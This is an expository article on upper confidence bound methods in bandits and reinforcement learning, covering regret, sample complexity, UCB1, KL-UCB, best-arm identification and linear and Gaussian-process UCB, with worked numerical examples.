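# Upper confidence bounds and the number of episodes needed to reach a goal

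## What a bound on exploration counts

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. The agent usually starts out not knowing how its surroundings work, so it has to use some of its attempts to find out, which is called exploration. Much of the theory consists of guarantees that after a certain number of attempts the agent will do nearly as well as possible. Many of these guarantees concern upper confidence bound (UCB) rules, which score each option by its estimated value plus a margin for uncertainty and then choose the option with the highest score. The guarantees are reassuring for small problems, but whether they are still useful for large ones depends on how the number of attempts required grows with the size of the problem, and on how size is defined.

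### Options, mazes and episodes

The simplest setting is the bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. There are K options, also called arms, and T rounds. In each round the agent picks one option and receives a reward drawn at random from that option's fixed distribution. It does not see what rewards the other options would have given. The original application was the medical trial, with a drug for each option and a patient for each round. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) adds the example of a news website that picks a headline for each visitor and observes only whether the visitor clicks. In both cases the agent must divide its rounds between exploiting options that already look good and exploring options it has hardly tried.

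In a bandit problem, an agent's choice has no effect on what it can do next, but each move a robot makes in a maze changes which moves make sense next. Suppose the robot starts at the entrance and gets a reward of 1 for reaching one particular spot and 0 everywhere else. The standard model for this problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has S states (the cells of the maze), A actions (the four directions), and transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in each cell after each action. The robot doesn't know these fixed probabilities, which depend on things like whether its wheels slip or a wall blocks its way. A bandit problem with K options is an MDP with a single state and K actions, as Brunskill notes in *Fast Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

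Someone returns the robot to the entrance after at most H steps (the horizon), and each such attempt is an episode. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual protocol. Before episode n, the agent uses all the data it recorded in episodes 1 to n − 1 to choose a policy πₙ, a rule that fixes the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. It then follows πₙ to the end of the episode and adds the new data to its records.

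The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected total reward from that state until the episode ends. V(π) is the value of policy π at the entrance, and V⋆ is the value of the best policy there. If the robot gets a reward of 1 at the spot and the episode ends on arrival, V(π) is the probability that the robot gets there within H steps. Another convention gives the robot a reward of −1 for every step it spends away from the spot, so the value is minus the expected number of those steps. *DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) uses this convention for an agent that chooses its own practice goals. If the shortest route takes 12 steps and H is 50, the best policy has value −12 and a policy that never arrives has value −50.

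### Two ways to keep score

Regret adds up what the agent has lost by not knowing the best policy from the start. Over N episodes,

Regret(N) = (V⋆ − V(π₁)) + (V⋆ − V(π₂)) + … + (V⋆ − V(π_N)).

If the robot's policy in some episode needs 40 steps on average where 12 would do, that episode adds 28 to the regret. In a bandit problem, each round adds the gap between the average reward of the best option and that of the chosen one. An agent that never improves has regret proportional to the number of episodes N. If regret instead grows like √N, the average regret per episode shrinks to zero as N grows.

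Sample complexity is the number of rounds, steps or episodes an agent needs before it can output a policy π with V(π) ≥ V⋆ − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Losses during learning don't count toward it. The unit matters because N episodes can contain up to N·H steps. Researchers call such guarantees PAC, for "probably approximately correct".

The appropriate score depends on how much harm mistakes do during learning. In a medical trial, each bad round means a patient was treated badly, so regret is the natural measure. A robot practising in simulation can crash into walls with little harm, as long as it has learned the way by the end of practice.

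Both kinds of bound are usually written in soft-O notation, Õ(·), which drops constants and logarithmic factors. For example, 40·d²·log³(N)/ε² becomes Õ(d²/ε²). This makes bounds easy to compare, but the dropped factors can be large. In Chen and colleagues' proof for one maze-type algorithm, they include a constant of 40,000 and the cube of a logarithm. Such a bound is therefore good evidence of how the number of episodes changes when the maze doubles in size, but a poor guide to how many episodes to plan for.

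### From regret to sample complexity

A bound on regret gives a bound on sample complexity almost for free. Suppose an algorithm guarantees that its expected regret over N episodes is at most C√N, where C depends on the problem but not on N. Run it for N episodes, keep all N policies, and draw one of them at random, each with probability 1/N. The expected shortfall of the drawn policy is the average of the N shortfalls. That average is the regret divided by N:

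expected shortfall = E[Regret(N)]/N ≤ C√N/N = C/√N.

A bound of C/√N is at most ε once the number of episodes N is at least C²/ε². With C = 10 and ε = 0.1, this requires 10,000 episodes, and halving ε quadruples the number.

The policy is drawn at random because the last one, which one would expect to be the best, could come from a bad episode. A bound on a sum limits the average term, but a single term can be much larger than the average. Slivkins gives the bandit version as an exercise and remarks that neither the last option played nor the one with the highest observed average seems to work in general.

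So far the guarantee holds only on average over the draw. Markov's inequality turns it into one that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A nonnegative quantity exceeds m times its mean with probability at most 1/m, so the shortfall exceeds ε with probability at most C/(ε√N). Reducing this probability to δ takes C²/(ε²δ²) episodes, which for δ = 0.01 is 10,000 times as many as before. Jamieson's *Online Reinforcement Learning* gives a method that needs fewer episodes. A single run yields a policy within 2C/√N of the best with probability at least one half. The method repeats the whole run independently log₂(1/δ) times, rounded up, and keeps the policy that performs best in testing. Seven runs are enough for δ = 0.01, because the chance that all seven fail is at most 1 in 128, though testing takes some further episodes.

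The conversion works for bounds that hold uniformly over a class of problems, such as C√N. Instance-dependent bounds are smaller when the best option leads by a wide margin, and may grow only like log N. According to *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the conversion does not directly apply to these bounds, even though dividing one by N would suggest that far fewer episodes are needed, because when the average regret has become small enough, the algorithm still cannot guarantee an ε-optimal policy with probability 1 − δ.

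### Why the best current estimate is not enough

The greedy rule, which always picks the option with the highest average reward so far, can get stuck on a worse option after only two rounds. Suppose there are two options that return either 1 or 0, the better one returning 1 with probability 0.6 and the worse one with probability 0.5, and the rule tries each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better option returns 0 and the worse one returns 1. The greedy rule then never picks the better option again, because that option's average stays at 0 while the worse option's average, which includes its first success, stays above 0. The rule loses an expected 0.1 per round in one case out of five, so its expected regret grows by at least 0.02 per round forever.

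Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, identify what causes this in general, including in problems where one option's reward carries information about the others. The cause, which they call a decoy, is a false set of rewards that makes an inferior option look best but gives the correct reward for that option. Once the greedy rule's estimates match a decoy, it keeps choosing the inferior option, and the rewards it observes are consistent with its estimates. In the maze, a robot that follows a 30-step route and wrongly estimates that all others are longer will keep correctly measuring 30 steps and never find the 12-step route. For problems with finitely many possible reward functions, Slivkins and colleagues prove that whenever a decoy exists, the greedy rule, started with one sample per option, has a positive probability of getting stuck permanently.

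That probability may be tiny, and some researchers defend the greedy rule. If knowing a bad option's exact average reward is enough to show that it is bad, there are no decoys and the rule succeeds, although Slivkins and colleagues point out that any reasonable algorithm would succeed in such cases. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives near-optimal regret bounds for a greedy rule that works on a random subset of a very large set of options. It also gives a simple example in which the greedy rule has no regret after the initial pulls with probability 0.81, but misses the best option with probability at least 0.01. Expected regret still grows linearly in that example, because the rule never recovers from the rare failure.

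The standard fix is optimism, which Chen and colleagues trace to Lai and Robbins in 1985. The agent acts as if each option were as good as the data plausibly allow. An option it has tried a thousand times gets a score close to its average, while an option it has tried once gets one far above its average, because a single observation rules out very little. UCB1, the best-known version, uses a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of tries. In an MDP such as the robot's maze, the robot considers all the mazes consistent with its records and acts as if it were in the most favourable one, so it treats a corridor that might be a short cut as a short cut until it has explored it.

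Jamieson explains why this works. If the optimistic estimate is about right, the agent is already acting nearly as well as possible. If it is far too high, the agent is trying something it knows little about, and the estimate comes down. The unlucky option from the example above would keep a large margin after its single failure, so the agent would try it again.

### Closed doors

Optimism decides what to try next, but it cannot supply information that the problem does not contain. Suppose there are K closed doors with a prize behind one of them, placed at random with equal chances, and nothing on the outside to tell them apart. Any method amounts to opening the doors in some order. All it sees before the prize is a run of empty rooms, which tells it not to open those doors again and nothing about the rest, so there is nothing for a clever method to adapt to. The prize is equally likely to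 be in each position of the order, so the average number of doors opened is

(1 + 2 + … + K)/K = (K + 1)/2.

Searching 100 doors for the goal without repeating any takes 50.5 openings on average, and searching a million takes about 500,000. Opening a door twice only adds to this. An optimistic rule does no better, since it gives every unopened door the same score.

Random rewards make exploration take longer, because trying each option once is no longer enough to find the best one. Slivkins considers K options that each give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one that does so with probability (1 + ε)/2. Telling the better option from an ordinary one takes on the order of 1/ε² tries, and there are K options to check. He uses these problems to prove that for every algorithm there is some bandit problem on which the expected regret over T rounds is at least a constant times √(KT).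 No algorithm, including UCB, can avoid this dependence on K when the options are unrelated.

If the doors are instead in a row and each empty room contains a sign showing whether the prize is to the left or to the right, the agent can halve the range each time, and 20 doors are enough for a million. If the sign at the first door gives the distance to the prize, two doors are enough, however long the row. All three versions have the same number of doors but differ in how much one door reveals about the others.

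Jamieson uses a "combination lock", a chain of H states where one of the A actions in each state is correct. Any wrong action drops the agent into a dead end for the rest of the episode, and the only reward is at the far end of the chain. An agent that picks its actions at random collects the reward with probability 1/A^H per episode, which is about one in a trillion with 4 actions and 20 steps. An agent that can see when it has fallen into the dead end, and remembers which actions kept it out, can solve the lock one stage at a time, so it needs at most H(A − 1) + 1 episodes, here 61. If it could not see where it was, each failed episode would rule out only one of the trillion sequences.

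### What can stand in for K

So a bound can avoid depending on K only when the options are linked in some way, and the measure of size that replaces K depends on the kind of link. In an MDP, different policies are linked because they pass through the same states. A maze with 100 cells and four directions has 4¹⁰⁰ policies that assign one fixed move to each cell, far too many to try separately, but what the robot learns in one cell is useful to every policy that visits it. Bounds for MDPs therefore depend on the number of states S, the number of actions A, and the horizon.

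When there are too many states to visit, a formula may link them. If the average reward is a linear function of d numerical features, observations of a few options determine the values of all of them, and d replaces K in the bound. Slivkins notes that such bounds allow infinitely many options but can be overly optimistic if the assumed form does not quite hold. For example, an agent that relies on the distance signs in a building does very badly if some of them are wrong.

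The third measure applies when there is one particular place to reach. If a robot's target is 12 steps away, the number of episodes it needs should perhaps not grow with the number of cells on the far side of the maze, and still less with the number of positions an arm could take if the robot had one. An arm with six joints and ten settings for each has a million positions, and each is a goal the robot could practise. Under assumptions that include the linear one, Diaz-Bone and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the distance to the target and not on the volume of the set of goals.

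Bounds like these are hard to compare at a glance because they differ both in what they count and in what makes that count grow. One may count the reward lost over all episodes, another the steps until the agent can reach a whole set of states, and another the episodes until it can reach a single target. Each of these counts may grow with S, d or the distance, and a small number in one unit can be a large one in another.

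## UCB1: choosing among a fixed list of options

When options are unrelated, an agent has to try all of them, and an algorithm can only limit how many times it tries each worse one. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out how small that number can be in the long run and used upper confidence bounds to build a rule that attains it. In each round, their rule compares the next option in rotation with a leader, which is the option with the highest average among those tried in at least a fixed fraction of the rounds. If the next option's upper confidence bound is at least as high as the leader's average, the rule tries that option. Otherwise it tries the leader.

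The rule requires knowing the form of the reward distribution (normal, say, or yes/no) except for one unknown number per option, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. Its bounds were also hard to compute in general, because they depended on the whole sequence of past rewards. Lai proposed simpler rules in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (1987), and in 1995 Agrawal found scores that need only the total reward from each option so far. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer adapted Agrawal's scores into UCB1 in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002). UCB1 works for any rewards between 0 and 1, and its guarantee holds for every number of rounds.

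### The score and its margin

UCB1 tries each option once. From then on, in round t, it gives every option the score

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried that option, and it picks the option with the highest score.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent rewards between 0 and 1 have true mean μ, the probability that their average is above μ by a or more is at most e^(−2na²), and the same bound applies to falling below μ by a or more. UCB1 sets this bound to t⁻⁴, so 2na² = 4 ln t and a = √(2 ln t / n). The power 4 is a choice that makes the errors rare enough for the sum of their probabilities over all rounds to be finite.

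At round 10,000 the margin is 0.43 for an option with 100 tries and 0.21 for one with 400, so quadrupling the tries halves it. The ln t in the numerator makes the margin grow over time. While an option goes untried, its n stays fixed and t keeps rising, so its score slowly increases until UCB1 tries it again. UCB1 therefore never abandons an option permanently, as the greedy rule can.

### Counting the tries of a worse option

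Take an option whose mean μ is worse than the best mean μ⋆ by a gap Δ. Suppose UCB1 picks it in round t, having tried it s times and the best option r times. Its score must then have been at least as high as the best option's, and that requires at least one of these:

- The best option has been unlucky, with an average at or below μ⋆ − √(2 ln t / r).
- The worse option has been lucky, with an average at or above μ + √(2 ln t / s).
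- The worse option's margin is still wide, with 2√(2 ln t / s) > Δ.

If none of them holds, the worse option's score is below μ + 2√(2 ln t / s) ≤ μ + Δ = μ⋆ and the best option's score is above μ⋆, so UCB1 would have picked the best option.

The margin stops being too wide once s reaches 8 ln T / Δ², where T is the total number of rounds. After that many tries UCB1 can pick the worse option only through luck. For any fixed r and s, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of each kind of luck at no more than t⁻⁴. The actual values of r and s depend on the rewards, so the proof has to cover every pair they could take. There are at most t² pairs, which makes the total for round t at most 2t² · t⁻⁴ = 2/t². Summed over all rounds, 2/t² comes to π²/3, or about 3.3. Hence

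expected tries of the worse option ≤ 8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3.

Each try adds Δ to the regret, so the option adds about 8 ln T / Δ in total. Over a long run, options that are nearly as good as the best therefore add the most regret, although each try of them adds little.

### Ten options and a million rounds

Suppose ten options each return 1 or 0. One returns 1 with probability 0.5 and the other nine with probability 0.4, so the gap is 0.1. For a million rounds, ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8, and the bound allows about 11,050 tries of each worse option. Together the nine take at most a tenth of the rounds, for a regret of at most about 9,950. Dividing the rounds equally among the ten options would give a regret of 90,000.

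Lai and Robbins proved a limit in the other direction. It applies to any rule whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every problem of the class, a condition that excludes rules such as "always pick option 3". Imagine a second world in which one of the worse options has a mean just above 0.5 and everything else is the same. The rule must pick that option nearly always in the second world and hardly ever in the first, and it can tell the worlds apart only by trying the option. The evidence from one try is, on average, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two reward distributions. For yes/no rewards with probabilities p and q it is

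d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and d(0.4, 0.5) is about 0.0201. To keep the chance of wrongly dropping the option down to around 1/T, the rule has to gather evidence of about ln T. That takes ln T / d(0.4, 0.5) tries, or about 690 of each worse option. The limit is a statement about very large T, so at a million rounds it is a yardstick and not a strict minimum.

The sixteenfold difference between 690 and 11,050 comes partly from the proof and partly from the algorithm. At the end of the run all the scores are about equal. Setting 0.4 plus the worse option's margin equal to 0.5 plus the best option's margin gives about 2,500 tries of each worse option, far fewer than UCB1's bound allows. The proof adds a factor of about 4 because it requires the margin to shrink to half the gap, when in a typical run a margin about equal to the gap is enough. The algorithm adds the remaining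 factor of about 4 because the margin in its score is twice as wide as it needs to be.

### How KL-UCB closes the gap

Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, showed that UCB1 with a margin of √((ln t + 3 ln ln t)/(2n)) needs only ln T / (2Δ²) tries of a worse option to leading order, which is 691 in the example. The 3 ln ln t term is included for the proof. Even at a million rounds it is more than half as large as ln t, so they recommend leaving it out when running the algorithm.

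Their main algorithm, KL-UCB, replaces the margin altogether. An option's score is the largest q for which

n · d(average so far, q) ≤ ln t + 3 ln ln t.

The KL-UCB score is the highest success probability that is still plausible given the rewards so far. If an option has returned 0 on all ten of its tries by round 1,000, UCB1 gives it a score of 1.18, even though rewards never exceed 1. KL-UCB without the extra term gives it 0.50, because an option with a higher success probability would return ten zeros in ten tries less than one time in a thousand.

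Garivier and Cappé proved that the number of times KL-UCB tries a worse option grows like ln T / d(μ, μ⋆). For yes/no rewards, this is exactly the Lai–Robbins limit. The same guarantee covers all rewards between 0 and 1, since yes/no rewards are the hardest case for a given mean. Replacing d(p, q) with 2(p − q)² gives UCB with the narrower margin. Since d(p, q) is never smaller than 2(p − q)², KL-UCB's guarantee is never worse than that version's.

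For means near one half, the two divergences almost coincide (0.0201 against 0.0200 in the example), so practically all of KL-UCB's improvement over UCB1 comes from the narrower margin. The shape of KL-UCB's score matters when successes are rare. If one headline gets clicks from 5% of visitors and another from 1%, then over a million visitors the leading term for the number of times the worse headline is tried is about 560 under KL-UCB and about 4,300 under UCB with the narrower margin. UCB1's original guarantee allows 69,000.

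A rule can also exploit rare successes by estimating the variance of each option's rewards, which is small when the option nearly always returns 0. Auer and colleagues tried this in UCB1-Tuned, which did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially every case in simulations with two and ten options over 100,000 rounds. They could not prove a regret bound for it, and *UCB-min* (2026) still lists it as having none. A later variance-based rule, UCB-V, has a bound that is better than UCB1's when the variances are small compared with the range of possible rewards. In Garivier and Cappé's simulations, which included UCB1-Tuned and UCB-V, KL-UCB was the only method that always did better than basic UCB.

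### The worst case grows with K

The bound of 8 ln T / Δ per option depends on the gap Δ, which nobody knows in advance, and it grows without limit as the gap shrinks. The true regret doesn't, because choosing a nearly equal option loses very little reward. With a gap of 0.001 in the ten-option problem, an agent that never found the best option would lose only 1,000 in reward over a million rounds. Intermediate gaps are harder. At 0.033, the bound allows about 100,000 tries of each of the nine worse options, which would use up most of the million rounds and lose about 30,000 in reward.

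Splitting the options at a threshold gap Δ₀ gives a regret bound that holds whatever the gaps are. Options with smaller gaps add at most Δ₀T to the regret in total. Each option with a larger gap adds at most about 8 ln T / Δ₀, so K of them add at most about 8K ln T / Δ₀. These two amounts are equal when Δ₀ = √(8K ln T / T), which gives a total of 2√(8KT ln T). Apart from the constant and the logarithm, this matches the √(KT) that Slivkins showed no algorithm can beat.

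When one of K options is better than the others by about √(K/T), checking all of them takes all T rounds, so the agent spends a good part of the run on worse options. It loses about √(K/T) in each of those rounds, for a total loss on the order of √(KT). The average loss per round is then on the order of √(K/T), and keeping it to at most ε takes on the order of K/ε² rounds. Doubling the number of unrelated options therefore doubles the number of rounds needed, whatever the algorithm.

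An algorithm called MOSS removes the logarithm from the worst-case regret, bringing it to order √(KT). Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, give its margin as √(max(0, ln(T/(Kn)))/n), which falls to zero once an option has had an equal share T/K of the rounds. MOSS requires fixing T in advance, and on some problems it does worse than UCB.

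### Rare runs with very large losses

All these bounds concern expected regret, which is an average over possible runs and can be low even if a few runs have very high regret. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) proves that these high-regret runs are unavoidable for algorithms that match the Lai–Robbins limit exactly. For most continuous reward distributions, including normal ones, the probability that such an algorithm's regret exceeds x decreases only about as fast as 1/x. Roughly one run in T has regret proportional to T.

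The loss starts when the best option performs badly by chance in its early tries. An algorithm that explores as little as possible drops an option that looks poor after a number of tries proportional to ln T, and hardly returns to it. The probability of about ln T bad rewards in a row shrinks only as a power of 1/T. Overrating a worse option for the whole run would take a lucky streak of length proportional to T, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially.

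Yes/no rewards are somewhat safer. For two options with means 0.5 and 0.4, Fan and Glynn's formula for KL-UCB gives a probability of regret above x that falls about as fast as x^(−1.36). Wrong assumptions are more dangerous. If KL-UCB is tuned for normal rewards with a known variance, and the best option's rewards vary more than that, expected regret can grow as a power of T, with an exponent that can be close to 1, instead of as ln T. The remedy is to explore more. Multiplying the exploration term by 1 + b makes the probability of regret above x fall at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)). UCB1's wide margin leads to more exploration than the Lai–Robbins bound requires, but it gives some protection against runs with very high regret.

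*A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) proves that no algorithm can make large losses exponentially rare and also keep its regret growing more slowly than any positive power of T on each fixed problem. It also gives an algorithm that does make them exponentially rare while keeping the worst-case regret rate of √(KT). A medical trial in which one disastrous run is unacceptable would therefore do well to aim for the worst-case rate and give up logarithmic regret.

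Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, proved the first upper bounds on the probability of large regret for optimal algorithms when the rewards need not follow any particular formula. Where rewards can take only finitely many values, their bound matches the lower bound of Fan and Glynn exactly. The heavy tail is thus a property of optimal exploration itself, and refining KL-UCB won't remove it.

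Praharaj and Khamaru found a different drawback of MOSS. Under UCB1, the number of tries of each option settles close to a predictable value as T grows, so statisticians can treat the averages almost as if they came from an ordinary experiment, and the usual confidence intervals are valid. Under MOSS and eight related algorithms, the number of tries does not settle, and in simulations the averages did not follow the normal distribution that those intervals assume. Someone who runs a drug trial with MOSS gets better worst-case regret but can't use a textbook formula to report how effective each drug was. It is an open question whether any algorithm can have the better worst-case regret and still allow the usual intervals.

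UCB has another weakness when the options' averages drift over time. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) separates drift from noise in the individual rewards. One try of a noisy option teaches the agent little, so exploring it is worth less, but the UCB rule tested there does not account for this. Simulations with four options and 200 rounds compared UCB, using four different multipliers on its margin, with a rule that does discount noisy options. UCB matched that rule with a well-chosen multiplier when drift was the main source of uncertainty, but with none of the four when noise was.

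### Searching when losses do not count

An agent that only has to name a good option at the end should divide its tries differently. In the ten-option example, UCB1 spends about 97% of its rounds on the best option. That is right for minimizing regret, but most of those tries don't help settle whether another option might be better, because they don't reduce the uncertainty about the other options. Researchers call this task best-arm identification and measure performance by sample complexity.

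Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues (2012), in *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits*, designed an algorithm called LUCB to find a near-best option, using lower as well as upper confidence bounds. In each round it tries two options: the one with the highest average so far and, among the others, the one with the highest upper confidence bound. It stops when the second option's upper bound is less than ε above the first's lower bound, and returns the first. The returned option's mean can be more than ε below the best only if some true mean lies outside its bounds, and the margins are wide enough to keep the probability of that below δ.

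The expected number of tries is on the order of H ln(H/δ), where H is the sum of 1/Δ² over all options, with any Δ below ε/2 replaced by ε/2. For the best option, Δ is the difference between its mean and the second-best option's. With ε = 0.05, the ten-option problem has H = 1,000. If eight of the nine worse options had a mean of 0.1 instead of 0.4, H would be 250, and LUCB could discard those eight after a few tries. An earlier algorithm called Halving had a guarantee proportional to K/ε², which is 4,000 for both problems.

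The constant in the proof is 292, so for δ = 0.05 the guarantee comes to almost three million tries. Hoeffding's inequality shows that 4,800 tries of each option, 48,000 in all, would be enough. The result is useful because it shows which problems are easier. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues also proved that every algorithm needs on the order of K/ε² tries on the hardest problems, so the number of tries still grows linearly with K even when regret is no longer the score.

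### Infinitely many options

The number of episodes needed does not have to depend on K if the agent accepts an option that is good compared with the rest. Suppose it can draw options at random from an unlimited supply, and any option in the best fraction α will do. The probability that m random draws all fall outside that fraction is (1 − α)^m, which is at most e^(−αm). With m = ln(2/δ)/α draws, this probability is at most δ/2. For the best 1% and δ = 0.05, the agent needs to draw 369 options, however large the supply is. An algorithm for finite lists can then find a nearly best option among the 369 with failure probability at most δ/2, which keeps the total failure probability at or below δ.

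Chaudhuri and Kalyanakrishnan analysed this two-stage method in 2017. Aziz, Anderton and colleagues (2018), in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence*, report that it needs on the order of (1/(αε²)) · log²(1/δ) tries, with 1/α in place of K. Their own algorithm runs a KL version of LUCB on the options it has drawn. It can need fewer tries, and it comes within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound they prove. Their motivating example is machine learning with a huge pool of simple classifiers, where training and testing each one is impractical and similar classifiers are not guaranteed to have similar error rates.

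Drawing more options than are needed to make a good one likely can reduce the total number of trials. If 10,000 of a million options are good, a random group of 100 contains at least one of them with probability 0.63, but that one may be hard to distinguish from the mediocre options. A larger group takes more trials to test but is more likely to include an option that is clearly better than the rest. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) gives an algorithm that adapts the group size to this trade-off without knowing the options' means in advance.

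Aziz and colleagues include α because options within ε of the very best may be almost absent from the supply, so the search for one would have no bound. Including α makes the bound finite, but an option then only has to be good relative to what random draws turn up, and the best 1% of a poor supply is still poor. For a prize behind one of a million closed doors, α is one in a million, so 1/α is still a million.

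## Linear and Gaussian-process UCB: many options described by few features

If the average click rate of a headline on a news website is a linear function of d features, such as its length and a score for each of several topics, then the click rates of a million headlines depend on only d unknown weights.

In the linear bandit problem, each option is a vector x of d known features, scaled to have length at most 1. Its average reward is x·θ = x₁θ₁ + … + x_dθ_d, where θ is an unknown vector of weights shared by all options. The agent only has to learn θ well enough to recognise the best option, which it may never have tried.

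### The ridge estimate and the confidence ellipsoid

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, gave a version of UCB for this problem on which much later work builds. The algorithm estimates θ by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty λ times the squared length of the estimate. The penalty makes the solution unique even before the agent has tried d different options. If the options so far were x₁, x₂, … and their rewards y₁, y₂, …, the estimate is

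θ̂ = V⁻¹(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …), with V = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + …

The matrix V has d rows and d columns and records how much the agent has explored each direction. The uncertainty about an option x is its width,

w(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

Suppose d = 2 and λ = 1, and the agent has tried the option (1, 0) a hundred times and the option (0, 1) four times. Their widths are 0.10 and 0.45. The option (0.6, 0.8), which the agent has never tried, already has a width of 0.36, because its reward is a weighted sum of the other two rewards.

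Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, in all rounds at once, the true weights θ satisfy

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂)) ≤ b, where b = R√(ln(det V / det λI) + 2 ln(1/δ)) + √λ·S.

Here S is a known bound on the length of θ, and R measures the noise (for normally distributed noise, it is the standard deviation). The vectors that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂, which is narrow in the directions the agent has tried often and long in the others. Optimism then means choosing the option with the highest reward that any θ in the ellipsoid allows. That highest reward works out to

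x·θ̂ + b·w(x),

which is again an estimate plus a margin.

Linear UCB nearly reduces to UCB for unrelated options when each of the K options has its own feature, equal to 1 for that option and 0 for the rest, so that d = K. After n tries of an option, its width is 1/√(n + λ) and its estimate is its total reward divided by n + λ.

The size of b matters a great deal in practice. For d = 10, a million rounds, δ = 0.05 and λ = S = R = 1, the formula for b gives at most 12. The corresponding value in an earlier algorithm by Dani, Hayes and Kakade is 736, so its ellipsoid is about sixty times as long in every direction.

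### Why the margins add up slowly

As long as θ is in the ellipsoid, the chosen option's score is at least the best option's reward and at most 2b·w(x) above the chosen option's true reward. The regret in each round is therefore at most 2b·w(x), and the total regret is at most 2b times the sum of the chosen options' widths.

That sum stays small because a wide option cannot stay wide for long. Trying an option with width w changes V so that

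new det V = old det V × (1 + w²).

The volume of an ellipsoid with a given b is proportional to 1/√(det V), so an observation with w = 1 cuts the volume by a factor of √2. It does so by shrinking the ellipsoid in the direction about which the agent knew least. The determinant cannot grow without limit, either. Each round adds at most 1 to the sum of the diagonal of V, so after T rounds det V is at most (λ + T/d)^d. Taking logarithms gives

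sum of ln(1 + w²) over all rounds ≤ d ln(1 + T/(λd)).

With ten features, a million rounds and λ = 1, the right-hand side is 115. A round with a width of 0.5 or more adds at least 0.22 to the left-hand side, so there can be at most about 516 such rounds. At most about 11,600 rounds can have a width of 0.1 or more.

Since w² is at most 2 ln(1 + w²) whenever w is at most 1, the squared widths add up to at most 230. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T numbers is at most √(T × the sum of their squares), so the widths add up to at most about 15,200 over a million rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their sum grows like √(dT) and b grows like √d, so the regret grows like d√T.

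### Ten features and a million options

This argument does not depend on K, the number of options. With d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, d√T is 10,000, an average loss of 0.01 per round. With a million unrelated options, √(KT) is a million, which guarantees nothing because rewards between 0 and 1 already limit the total loss to a million.

These figures leave out constants and logarithms. The exact bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, for features of length at most 1 and average rewards between −1 and 1, is

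4√(Td ln(λ + T/d)) · (√λ·S + R√(2 ln(1/δ) + d ln(1 + T/(λd)))).

With the same settings as before, this comes to about 515,000, or 0.5 per round, where the largest possible loss is 2. The guarantee is therefore still informative at a million rounds, but it is about fifty times weaker than the soft-O version suggests.

An average regret of d/√T falls to ε after d²/ε² rounds. For ten features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, whether there are a thousand options or a billion. Dani and colleagues showed that with infinitely many options no algorithm can improve on regret of order d√T in the worst case, so a better proof could not remove the d² in that setting. Using features this way in tasks with many steps requires stronger assumptions, because a linear value function alone does not guarantee that exploration takes few episodes.

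Finding the highest score among a million options in every round takes a lot of computing. For some infinite sets of options the maximization is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also analysed a version that recomputes the scores only when det V has doubled and plays the same option in between. With ten features the determinant can double at most 166 times in a million rounds, and the main term of the regret bound grows only by a factor of √2.

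### Gaussian-process UCB

The assumption that rewards are a weighted sum of a few features is strong. Temperatures in a building, for example, vary smoothly from place to place, but no short formula gives them. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) replaces the features with a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that specifies how closely the rewards of two options x and x′ are related. Its algorithm, GP-UCB, treats the unknown reward function f as a draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of options are jointly normal.

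After some rounds with rewards y, the estimate and the uncertainty for an option x are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y and σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

In these formulas, K is the matrix of kernel values between the options tried so far, not the number of options, and k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and those options. GP-UCB picks the option with the highest μ(x) + β·σ(x), where β increases slowly over time. With the linear kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′, this is the same rule as before, with σ(x) = √λ·w(x).

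The squared exponential kernel, exp(−s²/2l²), is a popular choice for smooth functions. Here s is the distance between two options and l is a length scale. Suppose an agent tries one option a hundred times, with λ = 1. The uncertainty σ at that option falls from 1 to 0.10. One length scale away it falls only to 0.80, and three length scales away it hardly changes.

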